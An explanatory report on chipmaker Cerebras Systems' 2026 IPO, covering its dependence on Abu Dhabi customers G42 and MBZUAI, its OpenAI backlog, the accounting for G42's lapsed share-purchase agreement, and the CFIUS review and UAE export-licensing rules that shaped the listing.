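# Cerebras's dependence on UAE customers and OpenAI at its 2026 IPO

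## Cerebras, its customers and the two attempts to list

Cerebras Systems, a chipmaker in Sunnyvale, California, went public in May 2026. Two linked institutions in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had supplied 86 percent of its 2025 revenue. But most of the $24.6 billion of contracted work that Cerebras had yet to deliver was for a different customer, the American company OpenAI, whose agreement had brought in no revenue by the end of 2025.

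### What Cerebras sells

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut the wafer into separate chips. A large AI model needs more memory and computing power than one such chip offers, so its operators spread the work over many chips and pass data between them through cables and switches. This is slower and uses more power than moving data within a chip. Cerebras instead makes each wafer into a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. It measures 46,225 square millimetres, compared with about 840 for the largest earlier chip, according to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed three days before trading began. The processor is 58 times the size of the B200, a chip from Nvidia, the market leader.

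Earlier attempts at wafer-sized processors failed partly because every wafer has flaws. Chipmakers normally discard or downgrade the chips that contain flaws, but that doesn't help when the whole wafer is one chip. Cerebras builds in spare circuits and routes signals around the flaws. The wafer-sized chip's advantage is mainly in inference, which is running a finished AI model to produce answers (training is the earlier stage, in which developers build the model from data). Cerebras says that in tests with open-source models its systems are, in the best case, 15 times as fast as leading systems built on graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells.

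Cerebras earns money by selling machines and, more recently, by renting out computing capacity. Customers who buy machines usually put them in their own data centres. Cerebras books the revenue from a sale once control passes to the buyer, which happens at shipment, at delivery, or after acceptance tests if the contract calls for them. When it rents out capacity, Cerebras keeps the machines, runs them in data centres that it mostly leases, and books the revenue over the life of the contract. Some customers reserve a fixed amount of capacity, generally on take-or-pay terms, so they pay whether or not they use it. Others pay as they go, often by the token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes.

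A hardware sale brings in all its revenue at once, apart from support fees. A rental contract brings in revenue for years, but Cerebras must first build the machines and commit to a building to house them. The company opened its inference cloud in August 2024. Its spending on property and equipment rose from $23.4 million that year to $382.7 million in 2025, mainly for systems to serve the cloud business.

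Revenue grew quickly from a very small base. Gross margin, in the last column, is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what the company sold.

| Year | Total revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | 12% |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 33% |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 42% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 39% |

Of the 2025 total, $358.4 million came from hardware and $151.6 million from "cloud and other services". The second figure is only partly a sign that the customer base was beginning to broaden, because it includes software support, the running of machines that customers own, and custom model-building as well as cloud services. Cerebras attributed the line's growth in 2025 mainly to support and services for the machines it had already sold in Abu Dhabi and to rising demand for its inference cloud in the second half of the year. By the third quarter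 of 2026, cloud and other services had overtaken hardware, at $141.9 million against $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

Cerebras lost $145.9 million from operations in 2025 but reported net income of $237.8 million because of a one-time accounting gain of $363.3 million. The gain arose when an agreement to sell preferred shares at a fixed price lapsed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) both gave the profit as $87.9 million, which is the portion of net income belonging to holders of common stock. Because its operations lose money, Cerebras has little to fall back on if a large customer leaves.

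### The three customers

Group 42 Holding, or G42, is an Abu Dhabi technology group with companies in energy, finance, cloud infrastructure, security and healthcare. It has been both a shareholder in Cerebras and a customer. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, is devoted entirely to AI. In 2025 MBZUAI accounted for 62 percent of Cerebras's revenue and G42 for 24 percent. Cerebras reports that the two are related parties to each other, an accounting term for parties linked by control or significant influence. Because of that link, "the UAE share" below means their combined share of revenue.

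In December 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, signed a Master Relationship Agreement to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. The industry measures large data centres by the electrical power they can draw. The agreement accounts for most of Cerebras's $24.6 billion backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned. The backlog was about 48 times the company's 2025 revenue.

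Cerebras's other customers, from drug researchers to individual programmers paying by the token, together accounted for 14 percent of its $510.0 million revenue in 2025, or about $71 million. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, may become another large buyer. In March 2026 it signed a binding term sheet to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres, though the two companies still had to negotiate the final contracts.

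### What a prospectus is for

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Members of the public can't ask to see a company's books before investing, as large private investors usually can, so US law requires the company to file a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts, owners and risks.

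A prospectus changes before the sale as SEC staff comment on drafts and the company files amendments. The company adds the number of shares and the likely price late in this process. Cerebras filed its second prospectus on 17 April 2026 and amended it on 4 May and 11 May. The cover of the 11 May version still carried the standard notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The shares cannot be sold until the registration becomes effective, and even then the SEC has not endorsed them or confirmed that the prospectus is accurate. The company and the others who put their names to it remain responsible for its contents.

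Two sets of rules require the prospectus to disclose large customers. Item 101(c) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook on what companies must disclose, calls for a description of the business that covers, where material, any dependence on particular activities, products, services or customers. As National Law Review explained when the SEC amended the item, the list of topics is "non-exclusive" and the approach is principles-based, which leaves companies some judgement about what is material. Accounting rules give companies less discretion. A company must report in the notes to its accounts each customer that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue, although it need not name them. Cerebras's notes list a "Customer A" at 62 percent and a "Customer B" at 24 percent. Their names appear in the risk factors, a separate section of warnings.

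Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in their risk factors, partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so a warning alone is weak evidence of anything. The figures beside it and the contracts attached to the filing deserve more attention. Cerebras attached the OpenAI agreement, a 2023 supply agreement with G42 and two purchase orders from MBZUAI, all with some passages redacted as confidential.

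### Why concentration matters to a shareholder

Customer concentration is the degree to which a company's revenue comes from a few buyers. The most obvious danger is that one of them stops buying. Without G42 and MBZUAI, Cerebras would have had about $71 million of revenue in 2025, against operating expenses of $344.9 million. Cerebras warned that OpenAI, G42 and MBZUAI might need less computing, buy more of it from competitors, or become unable to buy for reasons beyond their control. The Abu Dhabi customers, for example, could be unable to buy if the US government refused to license exports.

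A buyer that knows its supplier depends on it can also ask for better terms. Some of Cerebras's customer contracts, including the OpenAI agreement, bar it from selling certain products and services to named competitors of the customer. The company acknowledged that such clauses may limit its ability to diversify. This is probably the least visible drawback of relying on a few customers, since a concession made to win one very large order can prevent the sales that would have reduced Cerebras's dependence on that order.

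Relying on a handful of orders for most of its revenue also puts Cerebras at risk of uneven results, because a shipment delayed by a few weeks can move tens of millions of dollars from one quarter to the next. Sales had not shown this unevenness before the listing. Revenue rose in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, from $66.6 million in the first to $171.4 million in the last. Gross margin was less steady, ranging between 31 and 44 percent.

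Cerebras also faced the risk that its largest customers would not pay. At the end of 2025 MBZUAI owed 77.9 percent of the money customers owed Cerebras; a year earlier G42 had owed 91.0 percent. Cerebras had set nothing aside for bad debts at either date and reported no material losses from them. It had also taken large advance payments from both institutions, which reduced the risk of unpaid bills but made it dependent on them for financing as well as sales. Revenue figures alone do not show this reliance on customer financing. In 2024 customer deposits rose by $640.3 million, and operations generated $452.0 million of cash despite an operating loss. In 2025 Cerebras delivered machines against those deposits, the balance fell by $285.9 million, and operations used $10.0 million of cash.

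Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, did not accept that the company's reliance on a few customers should alarm investors. He told Nolan and Goldman (2026), in *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double*, that public markets understand that companies such as Cerebras and Nvidia tend to have a few very large customers, and that those customers are the ones furthest ahead in AI. This is a fair description of the industry, since few organisations can afford an AI supercomputer. It does less to explain how concentrated Cerebras's sales were, because 86 percent of revenue from two related buyers is an extreme case.

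### Timeline

- **September 2024:** Cerebras filed its first prospectus. It never set terms for the sale, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026).
- **October 2025:** Cerebras withdrew the filing. Its stated reason, which SiliconANGLE quoted, was that the document "no longer reflected the current state of our business". Nolan and Goldman set the delay and withdrawal against scrutiny of the company's ties to G42, which had included a federal national-security review.
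- **24 December 2025:** Cerebras and OpenAI signed their agreement. They announced it in January 2026, with a value of more than $20 billion.
- **17 April 2026:** Cerebras filed publicly for a second time. Renaissance Capital estimated that the sale could raise up to $2.0 billion.
- **13 May 2026:** Cerebras priced 30 million shares at $185 each, above the $150 to $160 range it had given two days earlier, and so raised about $5.55 billion.
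- **14 May 2026:** Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol CBRS.

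## How G42 came to supply most of the revenue, 2021 to 2024

Cerebras delivered its first machines in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, when few organisations trained large AI models. In the letter that opens the 2026 prospectus, the founders admit that the timing was wrong. A few customers in supercomputing and the life sciences saw the machines' potential, but they "struggled to find a home" until ChatGPT appeared. Cerebras needed a customer that would order in bulk machines almost nobody else used, and G42 became that customer. For a time, G42 was also on course to become one of Cerebras's largest shareholders.

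### From shareholder to main customer

In 2021 G42 bought about 1 percent of Cerebras for $40 million through an affiliate, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle East business news service. That price implies a company valuation of about $4 billion. In September 2024 G42 still held less than 5 percent of the Class A shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses*, so any influence it had came mainly from its orders.

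Those orders paid for Condor Galaxy, a group of supercomputers that Cerebras built for G42 out of its own machines. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that all the systems the Abu Dhabi company had bought or ordered by September 2024 were for data centres in the United States. Cerebras also earns fees after delivery by running machines that customers own, some of them in buildings it leases, and it books those fees evenly over the contract.

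Cerebras earned $119.1 million from G42 in the first half of 2024, including 97 percent of its hardware revenue, according to *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*, a note by the private-company research firm Sacra. By subtraction, G42 also supplied about $18 million of the $32.1 million that Cerebras earned from cloud and other services in that period.

*Quick S-1 Teardown*, investor Turck's commentary on the 2024 prospectus, put G42's share of 2023 revenue at about 83 percent. In the table below, the dollar amounts for the two full years are estimated from the percentages.

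| Period | Total revenue | G42's share | Revenue from G42 | Revenue from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | about 83% | about $65 million | about $13 million |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% | $119.1 million | $17.3 million |
| All of 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | about $247 million | about $44 million |

Sales to customers other than G42 more than tripled in 2024, but from a very small base, and G42 still accounted for roughly $181 million of the year's $212 million increase in revenue. Turck had earlier remarked on customer concentration at C3, an AI software company whose two largest customers supplied 26 percent of its revenue. G42 alone supplied more than three times that proportion of Cerebras's revenue. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* concluded that government agencies and the big cloud companies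 had so far spent very little on wafer-scale machines.

The geographical breakdown in Cerebras's accounts does not show its dependence on Abu Dhabi, because the company assigns revenue to regions by the customer's billing address. In 2024 G42, an Abu Dhabi group, supplied 85 percent of sales, yet Cerebras reported $282.7 million from the United States and only $7.6 million from Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Nearly all of G42's purchases must therefore have gone through American billing addresses.

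### A very large order at a lower price

In May 2024 G42 committed to buy $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. (The Next Platform gives the deadline as February.) The sum was about 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue.

Cerebras's gross margin fell to 41.1 percent in the first half of 2024 from 50.5 percent a year earlier. Sacra's *Cerebras Margins Compressed by G42 Discount* attributes the fall mainly to a larger hardware discount for G42 in exchange for a high-volume order at a fixed price, partly offset by cheaper components. The comparison with early 2023 probably overstates the discount's effect. Services made up more of the revenue then, as Sacra acknowledges, and the margin must have dropped sharply later that year, because it was only about 33 percent for 2023 as a whole. The margin in early 2024 was higher than that full-year figure. These figures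 aren't enough to determine how much the discount cost Cerebras.

G42 could also buy Cerebras shares at 17.5 percent below their fair market value if it bought between $500 million and $5.0 billion of additional products and services. This amounted to a volume rebate at the expense of the other shareholders, whose holdings the discounted shares would have diluted. Cerebras had paid a customer in equity on a much smaller scale in 2020, when it gave one a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 68,213 preferred shares at almost nothing.

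Early in 2025, during the federal review of G42's planned share purchase, Cerebras and G42 agreed in principle to remove the prices and volumes from their May 2024 agreement, and they later terminated it. Cerebras booked roughly $369 million of revenue from G42 in 2024 and 2025 together, about a quarter of the $1.43 billion commitment. Demand from Abu Dhabi continued in 2025, when MBZUAI, a related party of G42, bought heavily. But the largest purchase commitment Cerebras had announced up to then did not turn into revenue on its original terms, which is relevant when assessing OpenAI's much larger commitment.

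### Paying before delivery

G42 and MBZUAI made some of their advance payments before placing a formal order. Cerebras records such money as customer deposits, which are a liability because it still owes the customer machines or a refund. The balance rose from zero at the start of 2024 to $640.3 million at the end of the year. Some of this money may not have come from G42, although G42 was by far the larger customer that year.

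Deposits count as cash from operations but not as revenue. The table below shows how they gave Cerebras a cash inflow in 2024 despite its net loss.

| Item, 2024 | Effect on cash |
|---|---|
| Net loss | –$481.6 million |
| Charge on the share-purchase agreement, which used no cash | +$401.3 million |
| Stock pay, depreciation and other non-cash items | +$88.8 million |
| Increase in customers' unpaid bills | –$130.7 million |
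| Increase in inventory | –$145.0 million |
| Customer deposits | +$640.3 million |
| Other changes in working capital | +$78.8 million |
| **Cash from operations (items may not add exactly because of rounding)** | **+$452.0 million** |

Without the deposits, operations would have used $188.3 million. That figure overstates the shortfall, because Cerebras would not have built up so much inventory if customers had not paid it to do so. Still, the customers' deposits were seven and a half times the $85.0 million that Cerebras raised from investors by selling shares that year.

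Cerebras's contracts allow it to spend some customer advances only on meeting its obligations to the customer who paid them, and it reports these advances as restricted cash. At the end of 2024, restricted cash made up $361.8 million of its $582.0 million in cash. If a customer pays an advance but never places a purchase order, it can demand back whatever Cerebras has not already paid to suppliers, and it takes over Cerebras's rights to any inventory bought with the rest.

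Cerebras also extended credit to G42, which owed it about $125 million in unpaid bills at the end of 2024. A serious dispute with G42 at that point would have put future orders, payment for delivered machines, and part of Cerebras's cash at risk.

### The agreement to sell G42 shares

Also in May 2024, Cerebras agreed to sell a new series of preferred shares, which start-ups commonly sell to investors and which carry extra rights, such as being paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold. An entity affiliated with G42 was to buy 22,851,296 of them for $335 million, or $14.66 each, if regulators approved. The purchase would have given G42 roughly one in seven of the shares then in issue. Other investors bought the remaining shares in the round between July and September 2024. In September the companies switched G42's portion to a separate series with different voting rights.

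G42 agreed to pay $14.66 a share, a little over half the roughly $27.74 that buyers of the previous series had paid. The other investors in the 2024 round also paid $14.66, so the price itself was not a special favour to G42. But G42's price stayed fixed for an unusually long time while the deal waited for approval. In June 2024, a month after agreeing the deal, Cerebras sent the SEC a confidential draft of its first prospectus, Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024). The shares promised to G42 were gaining value, and G42 had not yet paid for them.

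Most companies can agree to sell their own shares without any effect on profit. Cerebras could not, because holders of these preferred shares could demand their money back after certain events outside its control, such as some changes of ownership. Under the accounting rules, that made the promise to issue the shares a liability, and Cerebras had to revalue it at each reporting date and pass any change through the income statement. The calculation then went as follows:

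1. In May 2024 Cerebras valued the promise at zero.
2. By 31 December 2024 it estimated that each share was worth $30.56. Selling at $14.66 would therefore mean giving up $15.90 a share, and $15.90 times 22,851,296 shares is $363.3 million.
3. Another investor with a similar contract had completed its purchase in September, when Cerebras valued the shares at $27.02. The gap on that contract added $37.9 million, which brought the total charge for 2024 to $401.3 million.
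4. The G42 purchase had still not closed by 15 April 2025, the date after which either side could walk away. Cerebras no longer had to sell shares cheaply, so it removed the $363.3 million liability and recorded a gain of the same size.

The result of the multiplication in step 2 matches the reported liability to the nearest thousand dollars, so the 2025 gain almost certainly came entirely from the G42 contract. G42's part of the charge and the gain cancel out exactly over the two years, and no cash moved.

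The size of the charge depended heavily on estimates. Cerebras had no market price for its shares, so it valued them with a model that weighed possible outcomes, including a public listing. About three quarters of the 2024 charge fell in the third quarter, when Cerebras publicly filed to list. As a successful listing looked more likely, the estimated value of the shares rose, which increased the loss Cerebras had to report. The $481.6 million net loss therefore largely reflected better prospects for a listing rather than a failing business.

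### How the agreement distorted profit

The opposite mistake was possible a year later, when the same contract helped turn a loss into a profit. Cerebras publishes an adjusted figure that leaves out both the share-purchase liability and the cost of paying employees in stock:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported net income or loss | –$481.6 million | +$237.8 million |
| Remove the change in the share-purchase liability | +$401.3 million | –$363.3 million |
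| Remove stock pay | +$58.6 million | +$49.8 million |
| Adjusted loss | –$21.8 million | –$75.7 million |

Cerebras went from a large loss to a healthy profit on its reported figures, but its adjusted loss more than tripled. The adjusted figures are the better guide to the trend, but they understate the company's losses by excluding stock pay, which is a real cost to shareholders even though it uses no cash. If only the share-purchase liability is excluded, the loss grew from $80.3 million to $125.5 million.

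The $87.9 million profit that some press reports gave for 2025 is the common stockholders' share of the $237.8 million, which companies need to calculate earnings per share. Cerebras's preferred shareholders had a right to share in any dividends, so the calculation divides the year's income as if the company had paid all of it out. In 2025 there were on average about 91.5 million preferred shares and 53.6 million common shares, so 63 percent of the income, or $150.0 million, was assigned to the preferred shares and $87.9 million to the common. Cerebras did not actually pay a dividend, and the preferred shares were due to convert into common stock at the listing. Neither number is a good measure of how the business performed, since both include the $363.3 million gain.

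### What Cerebras gained and gave up

A chipmaker has to pay for wafers and components well before it can deliver a finished machine, and a young one has little money for this. Cerebras says the advance payments from Abu Dhabi reduced its need for working capital and helped it secure much of its early production. G42's orders also gave it large clusters to build and run when it had few other large customers. Sacra describes the company in this period as financed "more like a custom infrastructure build than a broad chip company". That seems right, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for machines on this scale in 2023.

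The hardware discount was the most direct cost, but the cheap shares would probably have cost more if the sale had gone through. In September 2025 Cerebras began selling a new series of preferred shares at about $36.23 each. At that price, the shares meant for G42 would have raised $828 million instead of $335 million. At the $185 listing price, they would have been worth $4.2 billion. Existing shareholders were better off because the sale failed, although nobody could have known this in May 2024, when the alternative was to do without the money. G42 later obtained far fewer shares through warrants that Cerebras issued from December 2025.

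The scrutiny that held up Cerebras's first attempt to list was a further setback, and Fortune (2026) noted that it also drew attention to how much of the revenue came from one buyer. In 2024, The Next Platform reported talk of a listing that would value Cerebras at $7 billion to $8 billion. In September 2025, a year after its first public filing, the company was still raising money privately, in a share sale that valued it at $8.1 billion, according to Sacra. That was about the value it had hoped to list at, even though revenue grew by 76 percent in 2025.

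## Federal security review and export licensing, 2024 to 2026

Two US government bodies had power over different parts of Cerebras's dealings with Abu Dhabi. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of stakes in American companies, so it could object to G42 buying Cerebras shares. The Commerce Department licenses exports, so it could stop Cerebras shipping machines to the Gulf. Neither limits how much revenue a company may earn from one country, so G42 could have supplied all of Cerebras's revenue without a CFIUS clearance or an export licence if it had bought no shares and kept every machine in the United States.

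### How a CFIUS review works

The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS, and its other members include the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, according to Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered* (2025). The committee can recommend that the president block a deal or unwind a completed one, but it cannot ban a deal itself.

A case usually begins when the buyer and seller file a joint notice. Once CFIUS accepts the notice, it has 45 days for a first review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation. The president then has 15 days to act on any recommendation. The committee can clear a deal or ask for conditions, such as limits on what the investor may learn about the technology. The companies can withdraw their notice only with the committee's consent, and if they file again, the review period starts over.

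CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels Understanding CFIUS* (2024) explains that the committee can also review a small stake in a company that makes critical technology, but only if the investor gains a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a part in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

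### Why G42 worried officials

G42 had worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that the US government has restricted on security grounds, and had invested in Chinese companies. Because of these ties, members of Congress feared that American technology supplied to G42 would end up in China. An investor with inside access could learn how Cerebras gets a whole wafer to work as one chip. The owner of a finished machine could resell it or let Chinese users run AI models on it remotely.

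G42 responded by cutting its ties to Chinese companies. To get Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the group cleared in 2024, G42 had to drop Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the US government, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, said in a statement quoted by NBC Miami that he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies". G42 later adopted compliance rules for American chips, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. Hit 96.7's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reported that these rules had approval under Commerce Department guidelines.

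These steps probably helped G42's case but could not settle it, because G42 had made its 2024 commitments to win approval for Microsoft's investment and CFIUS judges each deal separately. In February 2025, during the review, the new Trump administration promised faster treatment for some foreign investors and tighter limits on those from China. CP24 took this as bad news for G42 because of its history with Huawei. But G42 was based in the UAE, and Washington was seeking closer ties with that country, so it was hard to predict whether the faster treatment or the tighter limits would matter more.

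### Non-voting shares and the clearance

Under the original May 2024 agreement, G42 was to receive voting shares for its $335 million. Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of that plan, then changed the shares to non-voting and argued that the revised purchase needed no review. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice, and CFIUS was still considering the request when Cerebras published its first prospectus, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*.

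The argument had some merit, since an investor without votes is less likely to control a company. But the other tests that Mayer Brown lists do not depend on votes, so an investor with non-voting shares could still meet one by having an observer at board meetings or seeing confidential designs. G42 was also Cerebras's largest customer and had worked with it on a group of supercomputers, which gave CFIUS a reason to ask what G42's engineers would learn, whatever class of shares G42 held. CFIUS keeps its proceedings confidential, so outsiders do not know whether it asked.

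The review went on for at least another six months, longer than a single statutory cycle. Part of the delay had little to do with G42. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* reported on 25 March 2025, citing Reuters, that Cerebras executives were waiting for the White House to fill key posts.

Six days later, on 31 March, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Feldman thanked President Trump, G42 and the UAE government in a LinkedIn post that GovConExec quoted. The wording "all open issues" was the company's, and it could describe a clearance with or without conditions. The review was still open when Cerebras and G42 agreed in principle to remove the prices and volumes from G42's order. The timing suggests, but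 does not prove, that the committee may have been interested in the orders as well as the shares.

CFIUS's clearance, which came after a long review, removed an obstacle to the listing, but G42 did not complete the $335 million purchase. G42 had two weeks between the clearance and the 15 April deadline, and the deal did not close in time. In December 2025, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor.

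### Whether the review sank the first listing

The dates only partly support the link that press accounts often make between the review and the withdrawal of the first prospectus. Semafor, for instance, wrote that Cerebras had pulled the prospectus "amid scrutiny from US regulators".

The review caused Cerebras to miss its first planned listing date, in mid-October 2024. *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (Edwards, 2024) relayed a Reuters report that the unfinished review would probably force a postponement. Securities rules don't require a company to wait for CFIUS before listing, but buyers of the shares would not have known whether G42's $335 million was coming, or what terms the government might impose on Cerebras's largest customer. CP24 reported that in late March 2025 Cerebras's executives still intended to list once they had approval.

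They got the approval and did not list. The main events ran as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cerebras publishes its first prospectus |
| Mid-October 2024 | Planned listing date passes with the CFIUS review unfinished |
| 31 March 2025 | Cerebras announces that it has resolved all open issues with CFIUS |
| 15 April 2025 | Closing deadline for G42's share purchase passes |
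| 30 September 2025 | Cerebras announces $1.1 billion of private funding |
| 3 October 2025 | Cerebras asks to withdraw the prospectus |

Cerebras said in its withdrawal request only that it did not intend to conduct the offering "at this time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). But Feldman had said just days earlier that the private funding would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). The following Sunday, he admitted on LinkedIn that the company should have explained the withdrawal immediately. Newsio reported his reasons, which were that the business had improved and Cerebras wanted to file again with updated accounts and an updated strategy. He also told CNBC that the old prospectus was "out of date", according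 to CryptoRank.

The prospectus was out of date, but that only partly explains the withdrawal, despite Feldman's account. Cerebras had not updated it since September 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025), and its latest accounts stopped at June 2024. Since then the company had begun to move from selling machines towards renting out computing capacity. Cerebras therefore needed new figures, but it could have amended the prospectus without withdrawing it, as it did twice with its second one in May 2026. The document's age also does not explain why the company left the old figures in place for six months after the clearance.

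Cerebras probably withdrew its first IPO partly because it had already raised enough money to wait. Renaissance Capital had estimated that the IPO would raise $800 million, and by October 2025 the private round had brought in $1.1 billion. Market conditions are a weaker explanation for the withdrawal, because US listings were recovering by then, as Srivastava (2025) noted in *AI chip firm Cerebras Systems files to withdraw*. An earlier slump, which Srivastava attributed to uncertainty over trade policy, may explain some of the delay in the spring and summer.

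In the autumn of 2025, Cerebras would also have had to report in an updated prospectus that G42 supplied 85 percent of its 2024 revenue, and it did not yet have an agreement with OpenAI. Whether this influenced the decision is a guess, but waiting allowed the company to present itself to investors with a very large American customer.

CFIUS did not block G42's purchase, and its review was not the immediate cause of the withdrawal, since it ended six months before Cerebras withdrew its IPO filing. The review still contributed to the withdrawal, because if the committee had finished in early October 2024, Cerebras might well have listed that month with a prospectus only a few weeks old.

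### Which machines need an export licence

Export controls depend on where a machine goes and who will use it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, the Export Administration Regulations. In October 2023 BIS widened its licensing rules for advanced chips to cover several groups of countries. The UAE was in one of them, Country Group D:4, which BIS maintains because of concerns about missile technology. The rules cover components of Cerebras's CS-2, CS-3 and forthcoming CS-4 machines.

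By September 2024 Cerebras had a licence to export the CS-2 to G42 in the UAE, but it had not needed to use it because all of G42's machines were in American data centres or bound for them. The *Risk Factors* section of the 2024 prospectus stated that export rules had not hurt the company's business in the UAE up to then. Middle East AI News' *Cerebras to expand AI infrastructure to the UAE* reports that the companies built their supercomputers in America because Biden-era licensing restrictions kept them out of the UAE. Both accounts can be true, since the rules may have determined where the machines went without reducing the number that G42 bought.

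According to the 2026 prospectus, Cerebras now held licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4 to both G42 and MBZUAI in the UAE. The licences require the company and its customers to meet what the prospectus calls "rigorous security and compliance obligations" to prevent diversion or misuse of the technology. If either fails to comply, the government can revoke a licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines, and impose fines, criminal penalties or a loss of export privileges.

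### How US policy on the UAE changed

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to all countries. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The 2023 rules remained in force, so exports of these chips to the UAE still needed licences.

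The same month, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors, in a deal that allowed the UAE to buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The first licences for Nvidia went to American companies with data centres in the UAE and left out G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In October 2025, Cerebras was trying to expand in the UAE by securing 40 megawatts of capacity in Abu Dhabi, less than 1 percent of the 5 gigawatts planned for a joint US-UAE data-centre campus. The rules for exporting to customers such as G42 were still undefined, which frustrated executives including Feldman, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*.

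On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 itself. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor. The word "equivalent" appears to leave room for other makers' chips, though Cerebras also had its own licences by the time it filed its second prospectus.

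The largest change came in July 2026, two months after the listing. A new BIS rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and placed it in A:5, a group of more trusted countries. On its own that would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips in practice, since BIS was enforcing it only for certain groups. But the rule specifically keeps the requirement for the UAE and then exempts a list of approved recipients:

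- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations do not qualify, and nor do contractors or grantees of government agencies.
- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud-computing company. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

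The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, and neither MBZUAI nor Cerebras appears on it by name. Cerebras needs no licence to deliver a machine to G42 for G42's own use, but it does need one if MBZUAI's researchers will also use the machine, unless BIS counts the university as a government agency. MBZUAI is state-backed, but it is risky to assume that it qualifies, because state-owned corporations and grantees are excluded. Cerebras would also appear to need a licence, or a place on the list, to ship machines to a data centre of its own in Abu Dhabi.

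Companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and decide within 30 days. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises that UAE subsidiaries of American AI companies can consider applying, and that exporters must still check end users and sanctions even when the buyer is on the list.

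### Which revenue a licence refusal could stop

The table shows how these rules apply to the arrangements that matter for Cerebras. The MBZUAI entry assumes that BIS does not treat the university as a government agency.

| Arrangement | Licence needed after July 2026? |
|---|---|
| UAE customer owns the machine but keeps it in the United States | No |
| Cerebras ships to G42 or Core42 in the UAE, for their own use | No, until 6 April 2027 |
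| Cerebras ships to MBZUAI in the UAE | Yes; Cerebras holds licences |
| Cerebras ships to its own data centre in the UAE | Yes, unless BIS adds it to the list |
| Cerebras ships to OpenAI in the UAE, for OpenAI's own use | No |

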